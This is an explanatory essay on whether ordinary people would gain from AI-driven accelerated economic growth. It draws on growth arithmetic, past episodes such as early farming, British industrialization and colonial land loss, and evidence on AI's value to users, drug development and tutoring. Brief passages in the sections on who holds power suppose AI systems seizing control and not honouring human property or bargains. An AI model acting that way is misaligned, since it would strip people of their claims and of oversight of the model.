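# Whether humans would share in the benefits of AI-driven accelerated progress

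## What accelerated progress is, and what sharing in it means

In writing about advanced AI, accelerated progress means AI-driven growth in technology and output many times faster than the few percent a year that rich economies have managed in recent decades. Economists, philosophers and forecasters disagree about whether it will happen and how it would affect people. Most people might become far richer and healthier than anyone is now. The growth might instead be confined to machines and their owners, leaving everyone else roughly as they were. It might also harm people as an unintended side effect.

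Output is the total goods and services an economy produces in a year, and modest differences in its growth rate compound quickly. An economy that grows by a fraction g each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is about 23 years at 3 percent growth and about 2.6 years at 30 percent. After a decade, the economy would be about a third larger at 3 percent growth and nearly 14 times its original size at 30 percent.

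Technological progress is harder to quantify, so writers tend to count years of progress at the old pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century's worth of technological development in less than ten years. They reason that the world's research effort now grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total thinking work that AI systems can do grows more than 500 times faster than the human total. Once AI's contribution rivals the human one, the combined total grows at close to the AI rate. To illustrate the speed, they compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into one decade, in which the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926 and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, uses a similar measure, but only for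 physical technology such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft.

Such a speed-up would be uneven across fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, where researchers can get far by reasoning and simulation, and smaller gains in fields like drug development that depend on slow or costly experiments. People themselves would not speed up, so a tenfold acceleration would be like living through a century of ordinary change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

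Most of the arguments depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of paid work a person can do, using robots where needed. The research group Epoch AI defines it in nearly the same way, including physical work and any new tasks that might arise in the future. MacAskill and Moorhouse set a lower bar: outperforming at least 90 percent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The difference matters a good deal for wages. AI that meets only the lower bar might leave plumbers, nurses and builders in demand, perhaps at better pay, while AGI in the full sense could do their jobs too.

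### How fast AI is improving

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's original chart showed the horizon of the best models doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the chart in November with tasks that are more open-ended or take people far longer, and found some abilities still improving exponentially. ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's figures in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long people take. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent but made the horizons themselves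 considerably less certain.

AI is also speeding up AI development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

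Progress is clearest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff judged none of the results useful, Newsroom America reported. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's benchmark trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and found the extrapolated task lengths 33 and 41 times too long at an 80 percent success rate. With such mixed evidence, forecasts vary widely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation hosted by Patel (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo expected superintelligence, AI well beyond any human expert, in 2027, while Ege Erdil's median date for the automation of all work was 2040. The economy could also take years to catch up with the technology. Cotra suspects that many people who expect AGI very soon also expect it to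 transform the physical world slowly.

### Five ways to share in the gains

If the growth does come, the simplest way for a person to gain from it is as a buyer. When a medicine that was unavailable at any price in 2026 goes on sale, or something expensive becomes cheap, a person whose income has not changed is better off. Income statistics measure this gain poorly. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, notes that plentiful digital goods can be worth an enormous amount to people and still sell for next to nothing. The buyer still needs some income, and the goods that become cheap have to be ones that people want.

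That income can come from wages, if faster progress makes a person's work more valuable. It can also come from owning shares, a stake in a pension fund, a house or a field. Or it can come as a transfer, which is income or services that a person receives without work or ownership, such as a state pension, a basic income, free schooling or charity. More speculatively, a person might take part directly by keeping up with the speed of AI systems, either through an enhanced brain or through uploading, which means running a copy of the mind as software.

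Wages get most of the attention because most adults live on them today, but they are only one of the five routes. Epoch AI argues in an essay that AGI could push wages below subsistence, the pay that just covers what a person needs to stay alive, but that people might still live well on dividends, welfare and charity. Ruan worries that if machines do most of the producing, wages will stop being a reliable way to distribute claims on the output, and another way will be needed.

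Benefiting from accelerated progress is different from taking part in it. A retired teacher benefits if an AI-designed drug cures her cancer, even though she takes no part in the growth. A warehouse worker who loads computer chips for a shrinking wage takes part but may well end up worse off. Some people would reasonably mind being left out even if they were comfortable, but that is a separate complaint from being poor.

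### The economics behind wages and ownership

Marginal product is the extra output from one more unit of an input. If two bakers make 200 loaves a day and a third brings the total to 260, the third baker's marginal product is 60 loaves. In a competitive market, the baker's pay settles near the value of those 60 loaves, because an owner who paid more would lose money and one who paid less would lose the baker to a rival. A fourth baker might add only 20 loaves because the oven is already full. The oven is then a bottleneck, an input so scarce and necessary that it limits total output.

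Two inputs are complements when each makes the other more valuable. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) gives the example of farm machinery and farm workers. If everyone stopped farming tomorrow, the combine harvesters would stand idle and output would fall to zero, just as it would have in the year 1000. Two inputs are substitutes when one can replace the other. A restaurant that can buy a cheap dishwashing machine will not pay much for someone to wash plates by hand. Past machines have mostly substituted for human labor in some tasks and complemented it in the rest. Models of wages differ on whether AGI would still complement human labor in any way.

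Capital is everything productive except human labor and natural resources, so it includes ovens, factories, chips, robots and AI systems. The labor share is the part of total income that goes to workers as wages, and the capital share is the part that goes to owners. Say the bakery has $1,000 a day left after it has paid for flour, power and rent. If $600 of that goes to its bakers and $400 to its owner, the labor share is 60 percent. The owner then installs machines, the amount left each day rises to $3,000, and the bakers get $750 of it. The labor share has dropped to 25 percent, but the bakers as a group earn $150 a day more than before.

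### More than before, and more of the whole

The bakers have made an absolute gain, because they have more than before, but suffered a relative loss, because they have a smaller share of the whole. The same can happen to humanity. People's total income is total output multiplied by the human share of it. If output grows 1,000-fold while the human share falls from 100 percent to 1 percent, people together have 10 times as much as before. They would break even at a share of 0.1 percent. At 30 percent growth a year, the 1,000-fold increase would take about 26 years. Over that time the human share would shrink by about 16 percent a year, while people's total income would rise by about 9 percent a year, several times faster than in a rich country now.

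The human share includes income from capital as well as from labor. Today people own nearly all capital, directly or through firms, funds and governments, so almost all income ends up with some human being. For the human share to fall to 1 percent, AI systems would have to hold property or power of their own, or the proceeds would have to be reinvested in building more machines, year after year, without any person getting to consume them.

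The arithmetic also leaves out how income is divided. If 100 people have one unit of income each and growth raises their total tenfold, they have 1,000 units between them. If one person gets 950 of those, the other 99 have about half a unit each, half what they had before. How concentrated ownership is at the start therefore matters a great deal.

Whether people share in the benefits also depends on prices, especially the price of land. AGI would not make everything abundant. Ruan lists energy, land, minerals, human attention and positional goods among the things that may stay scarce. Positional goods are those that only a few people can have however rich everyone gets, such as a house on the best street. If a household's income rises tenfold but rents rise twentyfold because data centers and power plants compete for the same land, the household can buy far more gadgets but afford only half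 as much housing. Epoch AI describes an extreme case in which AI systems bid so much for land that food becomes expensive to grow, and a person's wages no longer buy enough of it.

The sum also excludes political power, which depends more on relative position than on comfort. People with ten times their old income but only 1 percent of the world's resources could be very well off and still have little say over what happens next, including whether they keep that 1 percent.

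Land prices also show how being bypassed differs from being harmed, and how easily the first turns into the second. People are bypassed when growth happens elsewhere and their own circumstances stay roughly the same. A farmer who owns her fields and eats what she grows might be bypassed by an AI boom in the next valley. Her neighbor, who has the same income but rents, faces a higher rent and is worse off, although nobody has taken anything from him or wished him ill. Whether growth elsewhere harms someone depends largely on whether they have to compete with the growing part of the economy for something scarce.

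### Who holds the power

A bakery's owner can keep the profit because courts, and ultimately police, enforce the owner's claim to it. The same is true of shares, pensions and title to land. If human law and property stay in force through the acceleration, who gains will depend on economics and politics, including who owns the machines, what a person's labor is worth, what governments tax and whom they pay. People whose work has lost its value can still have a great deal if they own something or others vote to support them.

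If AI systems hold the power, a share certificate is worth only what they allow. What people receive then depends on what the systems want and whether they have reasons to keep bargains that people can no longer enforce. In Patel's conversation, Kokotajlo and Erdil also discussed how well future AIs, far more numerous and capable than humans, would treat people, and how much comfort to take from the fact that current AIs mostly seem nice.

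Whether people share in the benefits can depend on whether human law still holds, and either case could be better for them. Under human law, a person with no property and no vote might get nothing from a 1,000-fold increase in output, while without it, AI systems that cared about people might provide for everyone. But a fund that gave every adult on Earth an equal stake in the machines would protect people well under human law and might be worthless without it.

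MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a good outcome could give everyone a life that today's billionaires would envy. The dangers they list along the way include AI takeover and, separately, takeover by the people who control superintelligence. The second danger fits neither case neatly, because humans would still be in charge, but a share or a vote held by anyone outside the ruling group would count only as far as the rulers chose to honor it, much as it would if AI systems ruled.

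## What earlier accelerations did to the people who lived through them

Growth has sped up dramatically at least twice, first with farming and then with industry. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, treats both changes as jumps between long eras of roughly steady growth and uses them to guess what a third would look like. The estimates below of the world economy's doubling time in each era come from a magazine article, IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, and from the statistical model in Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998).

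| Era | Doubling time in the article | Doubling time in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 900 years | 909 years |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| A further era, if one comes | A week to a month | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

Farming economies grew about 250 times faster than foraging ones, and industrial economies about 60 times faster than farming ones. Hanson assumes another jump would fall in the same range. Dividing a doubling time of 15 years by those two numbers gives a new doubling time between three weeks and three months. The article's estimate is shorter because, in its model, the transition to the industrial era is still under way, and the number divided is the eventual doubling time of 6.3 years.

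The model combines the output of an old economy, x, with that of a new one, y, using the formula (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a). If a is 1, the two outputs add up. With a higher value, the new economy displaces the old one quickly, and with a lower value, the two complement each other and the changeover is slow. Hanson's best fit is 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with foraging for land and labor. It is 0.094 for industry, which employed workers freed by better farming and supplied farms with better technology.

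Two jumps are very little to extrapolate from, and most of the early data are educated guesses. The model also predicts timing poorly. If the industrial era had lasted for as many doublings as foraging or farming did, the next era would have begun in 1976 or 1996. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that the same record might show continuous acceleration without distinct eras. Hanson's numbers are therefore better evidence that growth can speed up enormously than that the economy will soon double every few weeks.

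We can learn very little about how people lived from estimates of world output before modern times. These estimates come mainly from population, because most people stayed close to subsistence and extra output went into feeding more of them. An economy could double in 900 years without living standards rising.

What a past acceleration implies for AI depends partly on whether the growing economy needed people's work, whether they owned anything it needed, and whether they could refuse or bargain. These conditions differed considerably among early farmers, British workers and the indigenous peoples whom colonists displaced.

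### Farming and the evidence from skeletons

Adult height depends on genes and on food and illness in childhood, so archaeologists use it as a rough measure of health. *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues, 2022) compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights their DNA predicted. Relative to those predictions, people of the Neolithic, the period when farming arrived, were on average 3.8 centimeters shorter than earlier foragers. Heights then recovered gradually, and by the Iron Age, some five thousand years after the first European farmers, people were 3.3 centimeters taller than Neolithic people, again relative to prediction. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because adjusting for ancestry reduced the initial drop to 2.8 centimeters, which was no longer statistically significant.

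Bones and teeth from other places show similar damage. At Dickson Mounds in Illinois, where people took up intensive maize farming around the twelfth century, George Armelagos and colleagues found about 50 percent more defects in tooth enamel than before, which are a sign of hunger or illness in childhood. Signs of anemia were four times as common, and bone lesions from infection were three times as common.

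Burial evidence can be misleading about health, though. Lesions take time to form, so a skeleton with lesions may belong to someone who survived an illness that killed others quickly. A fast-growing population also has a larger share of children and so buries more of them, which lowers the average age at death even if no one's chances of survival have changed. But these problems would have to be severe, and to skew the evidence in the same direction on several continents, for early farmers' health to have actually improved.

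The farming economy needed people's work, and the earliest farmers generally controlled the land they farmed. Neither protected them from poorer health, because larger harvests led to more births and the extra people ate the surplus. At first, individuals could in principle go back to foraging. Once the population had grown well beyond what wild food could support, most could not, so landlords and states could take a share of their harvest.

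Foragers who never took up farming had land that farmers wanted, but farmers did not need their work. A foraging band could not hold its land against a much larger village. Ancient DNA shows that farming spread through Europe mainly with migrants from what is now Turkey, whose descendants absorbed or displaced most of the local foragers.

Population growth absorbed the gains early farmers made. Human population growth is unlikely to do the same now, since birth rates have fallen almost everywhere as incomes have risen, but growth in the number of AI systems could. Software can be copied much faster than people can reproduce, and if the copies compete with people for land and energy, they could absorb the gains from economic growth.

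### British wages during industrialization

Economists use industrialization as a comparison most often, because it ended well and has good records. But in its early decades, British workers gained much less than output figures would suggest. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) names this period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of industrial Manchester in 1845. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose 46 percent, but real wages (adjusted for the cost of living) rose only 12 percent. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose 90 percent and real wages rose 123 percent.

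Allen argues that wages lagged behind productivity because investment took decades to catch up with invention. New machines needed mills to house them, and the growing towns needed houses and streets. Capital was scarce and firms could not easily replace it with labor, so owners of capital earned more. The profit rate rose from about 10 percent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 percent by the middle of the nineteenth, and capital's share of income rose from about 20 percent to over 40 percent. Workers on average saved nothing, so the money for investment had to come from profits and rents. As profits rose, investment rose from about 6 percent of output in 1760 to 11 percent in the 1830s. By mid-century there was enough capital for the new technology, and from then on wages kept pace with productivity.

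Wages took longer to catch up with output because the population was growing, and each additional worker needed housing and equipment. When Allen ran his model without population growth, wages hardly lagged behind output.

Pay trends also differed greatly between trades. *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (Allen, 2021) found that pay rose in cotton mills and on building sites while it collapsed in the hand trades. In 1820 one working man in ten was a handloom weaver. Cheap machine-spun yarn had raised weavers' pay from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805, but the power loom brought it back to 75 pence by 1830, according to figures in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020). The number of weavers fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. Displaced weavers crowded into the remaining hand trades, such as stocking knitting, and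 pushed pay down there as well.

Machines also took over lace making. Women working at home made five meshes (the small loops of a net) per minute, and plain lace cost 100 shillings a square yard. By the 1850s, steam-powered machines made 40,000 meshes per minute, and the price had fallen 200-fold to sixpence. Lace buyers and the unionized men who ran the machines benefited, but the women lost their trade.

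Crafts disputes how much workers as a class lost. Using newer data, he estimates that output per worker rose by about 38 percent between 1780 and 1840. Estimates of the rise in real wages over the same years range from 12 percent to 46.5 percent, though Crafts prefers Allen's series, which is near the low end. He also separates what wages could buy from what they cost employers. Between 1770 and 1840, wages rose by 27 percent relative to the cost of living, but by 40 percent relative to the prices of British goods, nearly as much as output per worker. The two figures differ mainly because exports such as cotton cloth became much cheaper, while workers' living costs did not fall nearly as far.

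By Crafts's figures, labor received 61 percent of national income in 1770 and 60 percent in 1860. Capital's share grew mostly at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 22 to 8.5 percent. If that is right, factory owners did not prosper by taking a larger share of income from workers. Workers' gains were still slow, at 27 percent over 70 years, or about a third of a percent per year. Crafts attributes this to slow productivity growth, and concludes that the period is a poor guide to a technology that raises output quickly and pushes labor's share down.

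Wages also leave out some of the effects of industrial towns on people. The Bank of England's *How does technological progress impact work* puts life expectancy at birth in England and Wales at 41.1 years in the 1810s and 41.2 in the 1860s. Life expectancy had risen in London, other large towns, small towns and the countryside, but the national average barely moved because so many people had left rural areas, where it reached 46.5 years, for large towns, where it was 33.

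British industrial employers needed workers, even when they had no use for a particular worker's skill. Most workers owned little that employers needed, and a weaver's loom lost its value along with the trade. Workers also had little bargaining power at first. Unions were illegal until 1824, modern collective bargaining developed in the 1860s, and most working men could not vote until 1867 or later. Wages had already started rising around 1840, so the first gains probably came more from employers' growing need for labor than from votes or strikes.

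### Indigenous societies under colonial expansion

Colonial expansion shows what can happen to people whom a faster-growing economy does not need. *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying in the Americas after 1492* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) estimates that about 60 million people lived in the Americas before Columbus arrived, and that the population fell by about 90 percent over the next century. Most of the deaths came from epidemics of smallpox, measles and other diseases, which war, forced labor and hunger made deadlier.

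The loss of land lasted much longer. *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples in North America* (Farrell, Burow and colleagues, 2021) compared the historical and present-day lands of tribes in what is now the mainland United States. It found that 42 percent of the tribes have no recognized land today. The rest hold, on average, 2.6 percent of the area they once did.

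Colonists needed indigenous labor in some places more than others. Spanish officials in Peru needed miners and drafted them by force, so the demand for their labor brought them misery instead of wages. In most of North America, settlers mainly wanted land. Indigenous people owned the land the growing economy needed, but settlers controlled the courts and the army, so owning it made them targets for removal. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but the federal government expelled the Cherokee six years later, and thousands died. Later losses were often legal. From 1887 the United States divided many reservations into private plots and sold much of the remaining land, and by 1934 tribal land had shrunk from about 138 million acres to 48 million.

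Many indigenous nations in North America could refuse or bargain for a time. While Britain and France were rivals there, both wanted these nations as allies and trading partners and offered them goods and treaties. The nations lost that leverage as settlers became more numerous and no longer faced a rival power.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, calls colonial rule possibly the closest precedent for a bad outcome from AI. The outcome he has in mind, which he considers unlikely, is a collapse in people's abilities. Colonial governments took land and children and suppressed religion, hunting and local government. Communities lost the adults the young would have learned from, and many people could neither keep up the old way of life nor succeed in the new one.

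Carvalho thinks competition from AI could start a similar spiral. He gives the example of AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind program that went from matching the median contestant in coding competitions to beating 85 percent of contestants. A student who hears about this has less reason to learn to code, so the next group of programmers is weaker and employers have more reason to use AI. Unemployment could make this worse by leaving children with fewer working adults to imitate.

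The comparison is strongest as a warning that a society can lose skills and confidence faster than it can rebuild them. It is weaker as an account of causes, because colonial governments used force, while people mostly choose to use AI. Carvalho also acknowledges considerable evidence that AI currently makes workers in customer support, medical diagnosis and software more productive. AI has no obvious equivalent of smallpox, without which the conquest of the Americas would have been far harder. A decline in the number of people learning to code would matter much less if people had another source of income and could still control the machines.

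E-International Relations' *The Silicon Conquistadors* compares humanity facing AI to the Aztecs and the Māori on the eve of European contact. One important difference is that companies build AI systems and try to train them to serve human purposes, whereas neither people designed the Europeans who arrived. The comparison becomes closer if that training fails or if the systems serve only a few people.

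### Which answers carry over to AI

AI that can do only some jobs would leave people in roughly the position of British workers in the Industrial Revolution, whom employers still needed overall. In Allen's model, wages recovered because capital and labor were complements, so building more mills eventually made workers more valuable. AGI that could replace people in every job would remove that protection, because more investment would not necessarily make workers more valuable. Horses had been useful for thousands of years before engines replaced them, so a long history of usefulness does not guarantee future demand.

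People as a whole own nearly all the world's capital, so in that respect they are much better placed than the weavers were. But many of them own little beyond their ability to work, like mill hands in 1820. If AI systems or a small group of people held power, the history of tribal land would be the more relevant precedent, because title deeds did not help owners who could not enforce them.

Bargaining power is the hardest to carry over. Adults in democracies can vote, which most British workers could not do in 1820, and welfare states already exist. Carvalho argues, however, that European elites conceded votes and welfare partly because unrest threatened production, and that elites would have less to fear if machines did the work and helped to suppress dissent. People whose labor nobody needs could not put pressure on an employer by striking, but their votes would still count as long as those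 in power respected the result.

### How long people might have to wait

Early farmers' descendants waited thousands of years to regain their height, and British workers waited about two generations for wages to catch up. If accelerated progress followed a similar path, the length of the wait would depend on what caused it.

A delay caused by slow investment should shrink when growth is faster. Crafts's growth rates imply that the British economy grew about 2.6-fold between 1780 and 1840. At 30 percent growth a year, the same expansion would take less than four years. If the pause ended because enough mills and houses had been built, a modern equivalent could end within about five years, provided that labor still complemented capital.

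Technical delays should shrink too. Crafts found that steam power contributed most to British productivity growth in the third quarter of the nineteenth century, nearly 100 years after James Watt's 1769 patent. Early engines burned too much coal, and engineers did not understand the science well enough to improve them quickly. AI systems that speed up research could find such improvements much sooner.

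Laws and careers are harder to speed up. The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote mainly to middle-class men, and Parliament did not extend it to many urban workers until 1867. State pensions followed only in 1908. Some of that delay came from slow communication and inexperience, since nobody had built a welfare state before, but much of it came because people who stood to lose opposed the changes. Faster growth does not remove such people's reasons for objecting, and it could give them more money to spend on resisting.

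People also adjust to economic change partly through the turnover of generations. The number of handloom weavers fell by nearly 6 percent a year between 1820 and 1850, slowly enough that some of the decline could come from older weavers dying and their children choosing other work. If the same decline took three years, almost everyone who lost their work would be in mid-career. Retraining might help them if any trade lasted long enough to be worth learning. A pension law that took ten years to pass would be far easier to afford after a decade of 30 percent growth, but a person who lost their income in the second year would need help by the third.

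## Cures, knowledge and cheaper goods

People can gain from faster progress without earning more or owning shares, because discoveries spread. Rivals copy successful products, patents expire after about 20 years, and prices fall toward the cost of production. Even handloom weavers could buy cheaper cloth. The strongest argument for optimism is that accelerated progress would leave almost everyone better off even if wages never rose, provided people kept enough income to buy the cheaper goods.

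In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep about 2.2 percent of the value of a new technology over its whole life. He reasoned that if they kept a large share, profits would rise noticeably whenever productivity did, so he compared the two in American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He estimated that innovators at first captured about 7 percent of the value, and that competition then reduced those profits by about 20 percent a year while everyone else went on benefiting. On these estimates, an invention worth $1 billion to society earns its innovators about $22 million on top of an ordinary return on their investment.

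Consumers share the other 97.8 percent with other companies and their shareholders, and the average doesn't show how unevenly consumers gain. AI companies might also keep a larger share than past innovators did, because a company whose AI systems did research much faster than anyone else's could stay ahead of its rivals permanently. But past innovators would have kept only 7 percent even if competition had never eroded their profits. To keep much more than that, an AI company would also have to charge much closer to what its products are worth to buyers.

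### What users gain from AI today

So far, users seem to be getting most of the value. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked about 2,000 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for money. Each person got one randomly chosen offer from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the share who refused each amount, the researchers calculated that the average user would need $124.50. Across 115 million users, the consumer surplus, or the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it, was $172 billion a year in March 2026, up from $116 billion in July 2025. A running tally by the same team, also called *What is generative AI worth?* (Nguyen), puts it at $183 billion in July 2026. The value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the increase came from new users.

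The companies earned far less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate of $14.2 billion in worldwide consumer revenue for 2025. Collis had earlier estimated that users received about 93 percent of the combined gains in 2024.

The typical user values AI less than the average suggests, though. Half of users would have given up AI for a month for about $11.40 or less, or $137 a year, while 12 percent refused even $500. The questions were also hypothetical, and the totals leave out harms such as addiction or lost expertise. The surveys are good evidence that AI companies do not capture most of the value of chatbots, but for most people that value is still small.

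### A century of progress, but in which fields?

Larger gains would have to come from new discoveries. MacAskill and Moorhouse base their forecast of a century of progress in a decade on a simple model of research with two kinds of diminishing returns: discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. Even so, a 600-fold increase in research effort over ten years would be enough to produce a century of progress. In their cautious scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold every year once it matches the human effort, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, which in the model produces more than 300 years of progress. They think slow experiments and scarce laboratory equipment would reduce that number, but probably not to less than a century.

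How much people benefit depends more on which fields advance than on the average rate of progress. A patient with heart failure, for example, would gain little if medicine made no progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that total progress could still reach a century's worth in that case, as long as faster-moving fields such as mathematics advanced enough.

Technological progress raised average incomes by about 1 percent a year over the last hundred years. Another century's worth would by itself multiply incomes by only about 2.7, and the gains might be delayed. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect abundant robot labor to add much more, but they warn that the wealth could become concentrated among a few people.

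### From a discovery to a treatment

Companies direct their research toward products for buyers who have money. *Global Framework on Essential Health R&D* (Chirac and Torreele, 2006) found that only 21 of the 1,556 new drugs that reached the market between 1975 and 2004 were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis, which mostly afflict the poor. Cheaper research could help, because charities could afford to work on diseases that no company would work on. But if machines and their owners do a growing share of the spending, companies will have more reason to research better chips instead of malaria.

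Testing a drug takes longer than designing it. Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs, is one of the most advanced medicines to come out of generative AI. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, took about 18 months to find a biological target and choose a molecule, and began testing it in people in late 2021. The company announced the first dose of the final, Phase 3 trial in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026). The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. Human testing would then have lasted eight or nine years, so designing the drug instantly would have saved less than a fifth of the total time.

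Much of the testing time is hard to remove. Doctors need to watch patients' lungs for about a year to see whether the scarring has slowed, and more computation can't speed up the disease. AI could do more to raise the number of successful drugs. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If choosing better drugs to test raised the success rate from 10 to 50 percent, the same number of trials would produce five times as many treatments, although each would take as long as before. A healthy 30-year-old would benefit greatly, but the treatments might come too late for someone with two years to live.

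Some delays depend on what governments and companies choose to do. Regulators authorized the first COVID-19 vaccines within a year of the virus's discovery because governments paid for factories in advance and companies ran trial phases in parallel. Even then, MacAskill and Moorhouse note, the key American advisory meeting on Pfizer's vaccine took place nearly a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator had to give 15 days' public notice. Physical products also need factories, and MacAskill and Moorhouse put the usual lead time for power plants and high-tech factories at one to three years, not counting permits.

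### Knowledge that is cheap to copy

Medical advice and teaching avoid many of these delays, because software can reach a billion phones without a new factory. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft AI compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 percent of the time, and physicians with reference materials were right 36 percent of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80 and 47 percent.

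These large differences suggest that AI could already give many people a better diagnosis than the doctor they would otherwise see. It is less clear whether patients would recover more often. Real patients, unlike simulated ones, may leave out embarrassing symptoms or skip their blood tests, and a correct diagnosis is of limited use in a clinic that lacks the drug the patient needs.

Education has better evidence on outcomes, because researchers have run randomized trials with real students. Three of them reported in 2026:

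- In Sierra Leone, eight weeks of teacher-led use of Google's Gemini tutor raised math scores by 0.26 standard deviations, according to Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026). That is more than a year of typical progress there, and enough to move a middling student to about the 60th percentile. Stronger students gained most.
- In 18 Tennessee middle schools, Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, found small gains from Khan Academy exercises with an AI tutor. Students seldom used the tutor, and the gains resembled those from the exercises without it.
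- At an American university, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, found that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course. A middling student would drop to about the 36th percentile.

The trials differed in age group, subject and software, so they cannot show why the results conflict. One plausible explanation is that teachers in Sierra Leone made sure students used the tutor for practice, while university students could let it do their thinking for them. The most favorable trial also came from Google, which was testing its own product. Access to a good tutor that costs almost nothing does not guarantee that anyone learns more.

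### Whether people can afford it, and where

HIV treatment shows that new drugs can be slow to reach poor countries, and that their prices can fall a long way. Effective drug combinations came into use in rich countries in 1996, at more than $10,000 a year per patient. In 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a version for $350, but by 2003 only about 100,000 of the roughly four million people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed the drugs were taking them. Millions died before treatment became widely available. Today a year's treatment costs poor countries less than $50, and about 30 million people worldwide receive it.

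Besides cheap production, access to the drugs required activists and governments to fight over patents, and donors to pay for the many patients who could not afford even the lower price. AI-designed medicines could reach patients more quickly because the factories and aid programs now exist, but the steps that depend on patent law and foreign aid would not speed up by themselves. Digital services also require internet access, which about 2.2 billion people lacked in 2025, according to the International Telecommunication Union. Poor countries could also buy more if their economies caught up with rich ones, but that depends on more than the spread of knowledge.

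### Goods that stay scarce

Some things would stay scarce however much AI improved production. Suppose buyers spend $100 million on the 100 houses around a lake. If everyone's income rises tenfold and they spend the same fraction of it, they will pay $1 billion for the same 100 houses. If only half of the buyers become richer, they will outbid the rest, who can no longer afford the houses they could before. Who gets goods in fixed supply therefore depends on relative income, even when everyone's income is rising.

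Status works the same way, because only a tenth of people can be in the top tenth. Human attention is also limited, because there are only 24 hours in a day and people cannot, on average, receive more attention from others than they give. AI tutors and companions may be good enough for many purposes, but a parent who wants a human teacher for each child needs one adult per child.

Rising rents can cancel out much of what a household saves on cheaper goods. Taller buildings and faster transport can make more land useful, and governments can allow more homes, but technology can do much less about the scarcity of status.

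### How far institutions set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their skepticism about AI hype, think AI will be transformative but will change the economy only as fast as people and organizations adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. They kept their main argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, though they expected AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and took the prospect of automated AI research seriously.

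One reply is that people have adopted AI very quickly. The share of American adults using generative AI rose from 45 percent in August 2024 to 56 percent in November 2025, according to figures from Bick and colleagues that Brynjolfsson and colleagues reproduce. But trying a chatbot is much easier than reorganizing a hospital, and the same research found that AI supported only 1 to 7 percent of work hours.

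MacAskill and Moorhouse give a stronger reply. They argue that only a few countries would need to relax their rules, because the rewards of fast industrial growth would be so large that others would feel pressure to follow. New companies could also build around AI from the start, with no old habits to change. Both points are persuasive for data centers and robot factories, but less so for medicine, where much of the delay comes from waiting to see how treatments affect the body, and for schools, where students have to do the learning themselves.

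If both sides are right about the areas they know best, output could grow quickly while the benefits people care about most arrive slowly. People would then miss out for a while, even though nobody had excluded them.

### Weighing the gains against the risk

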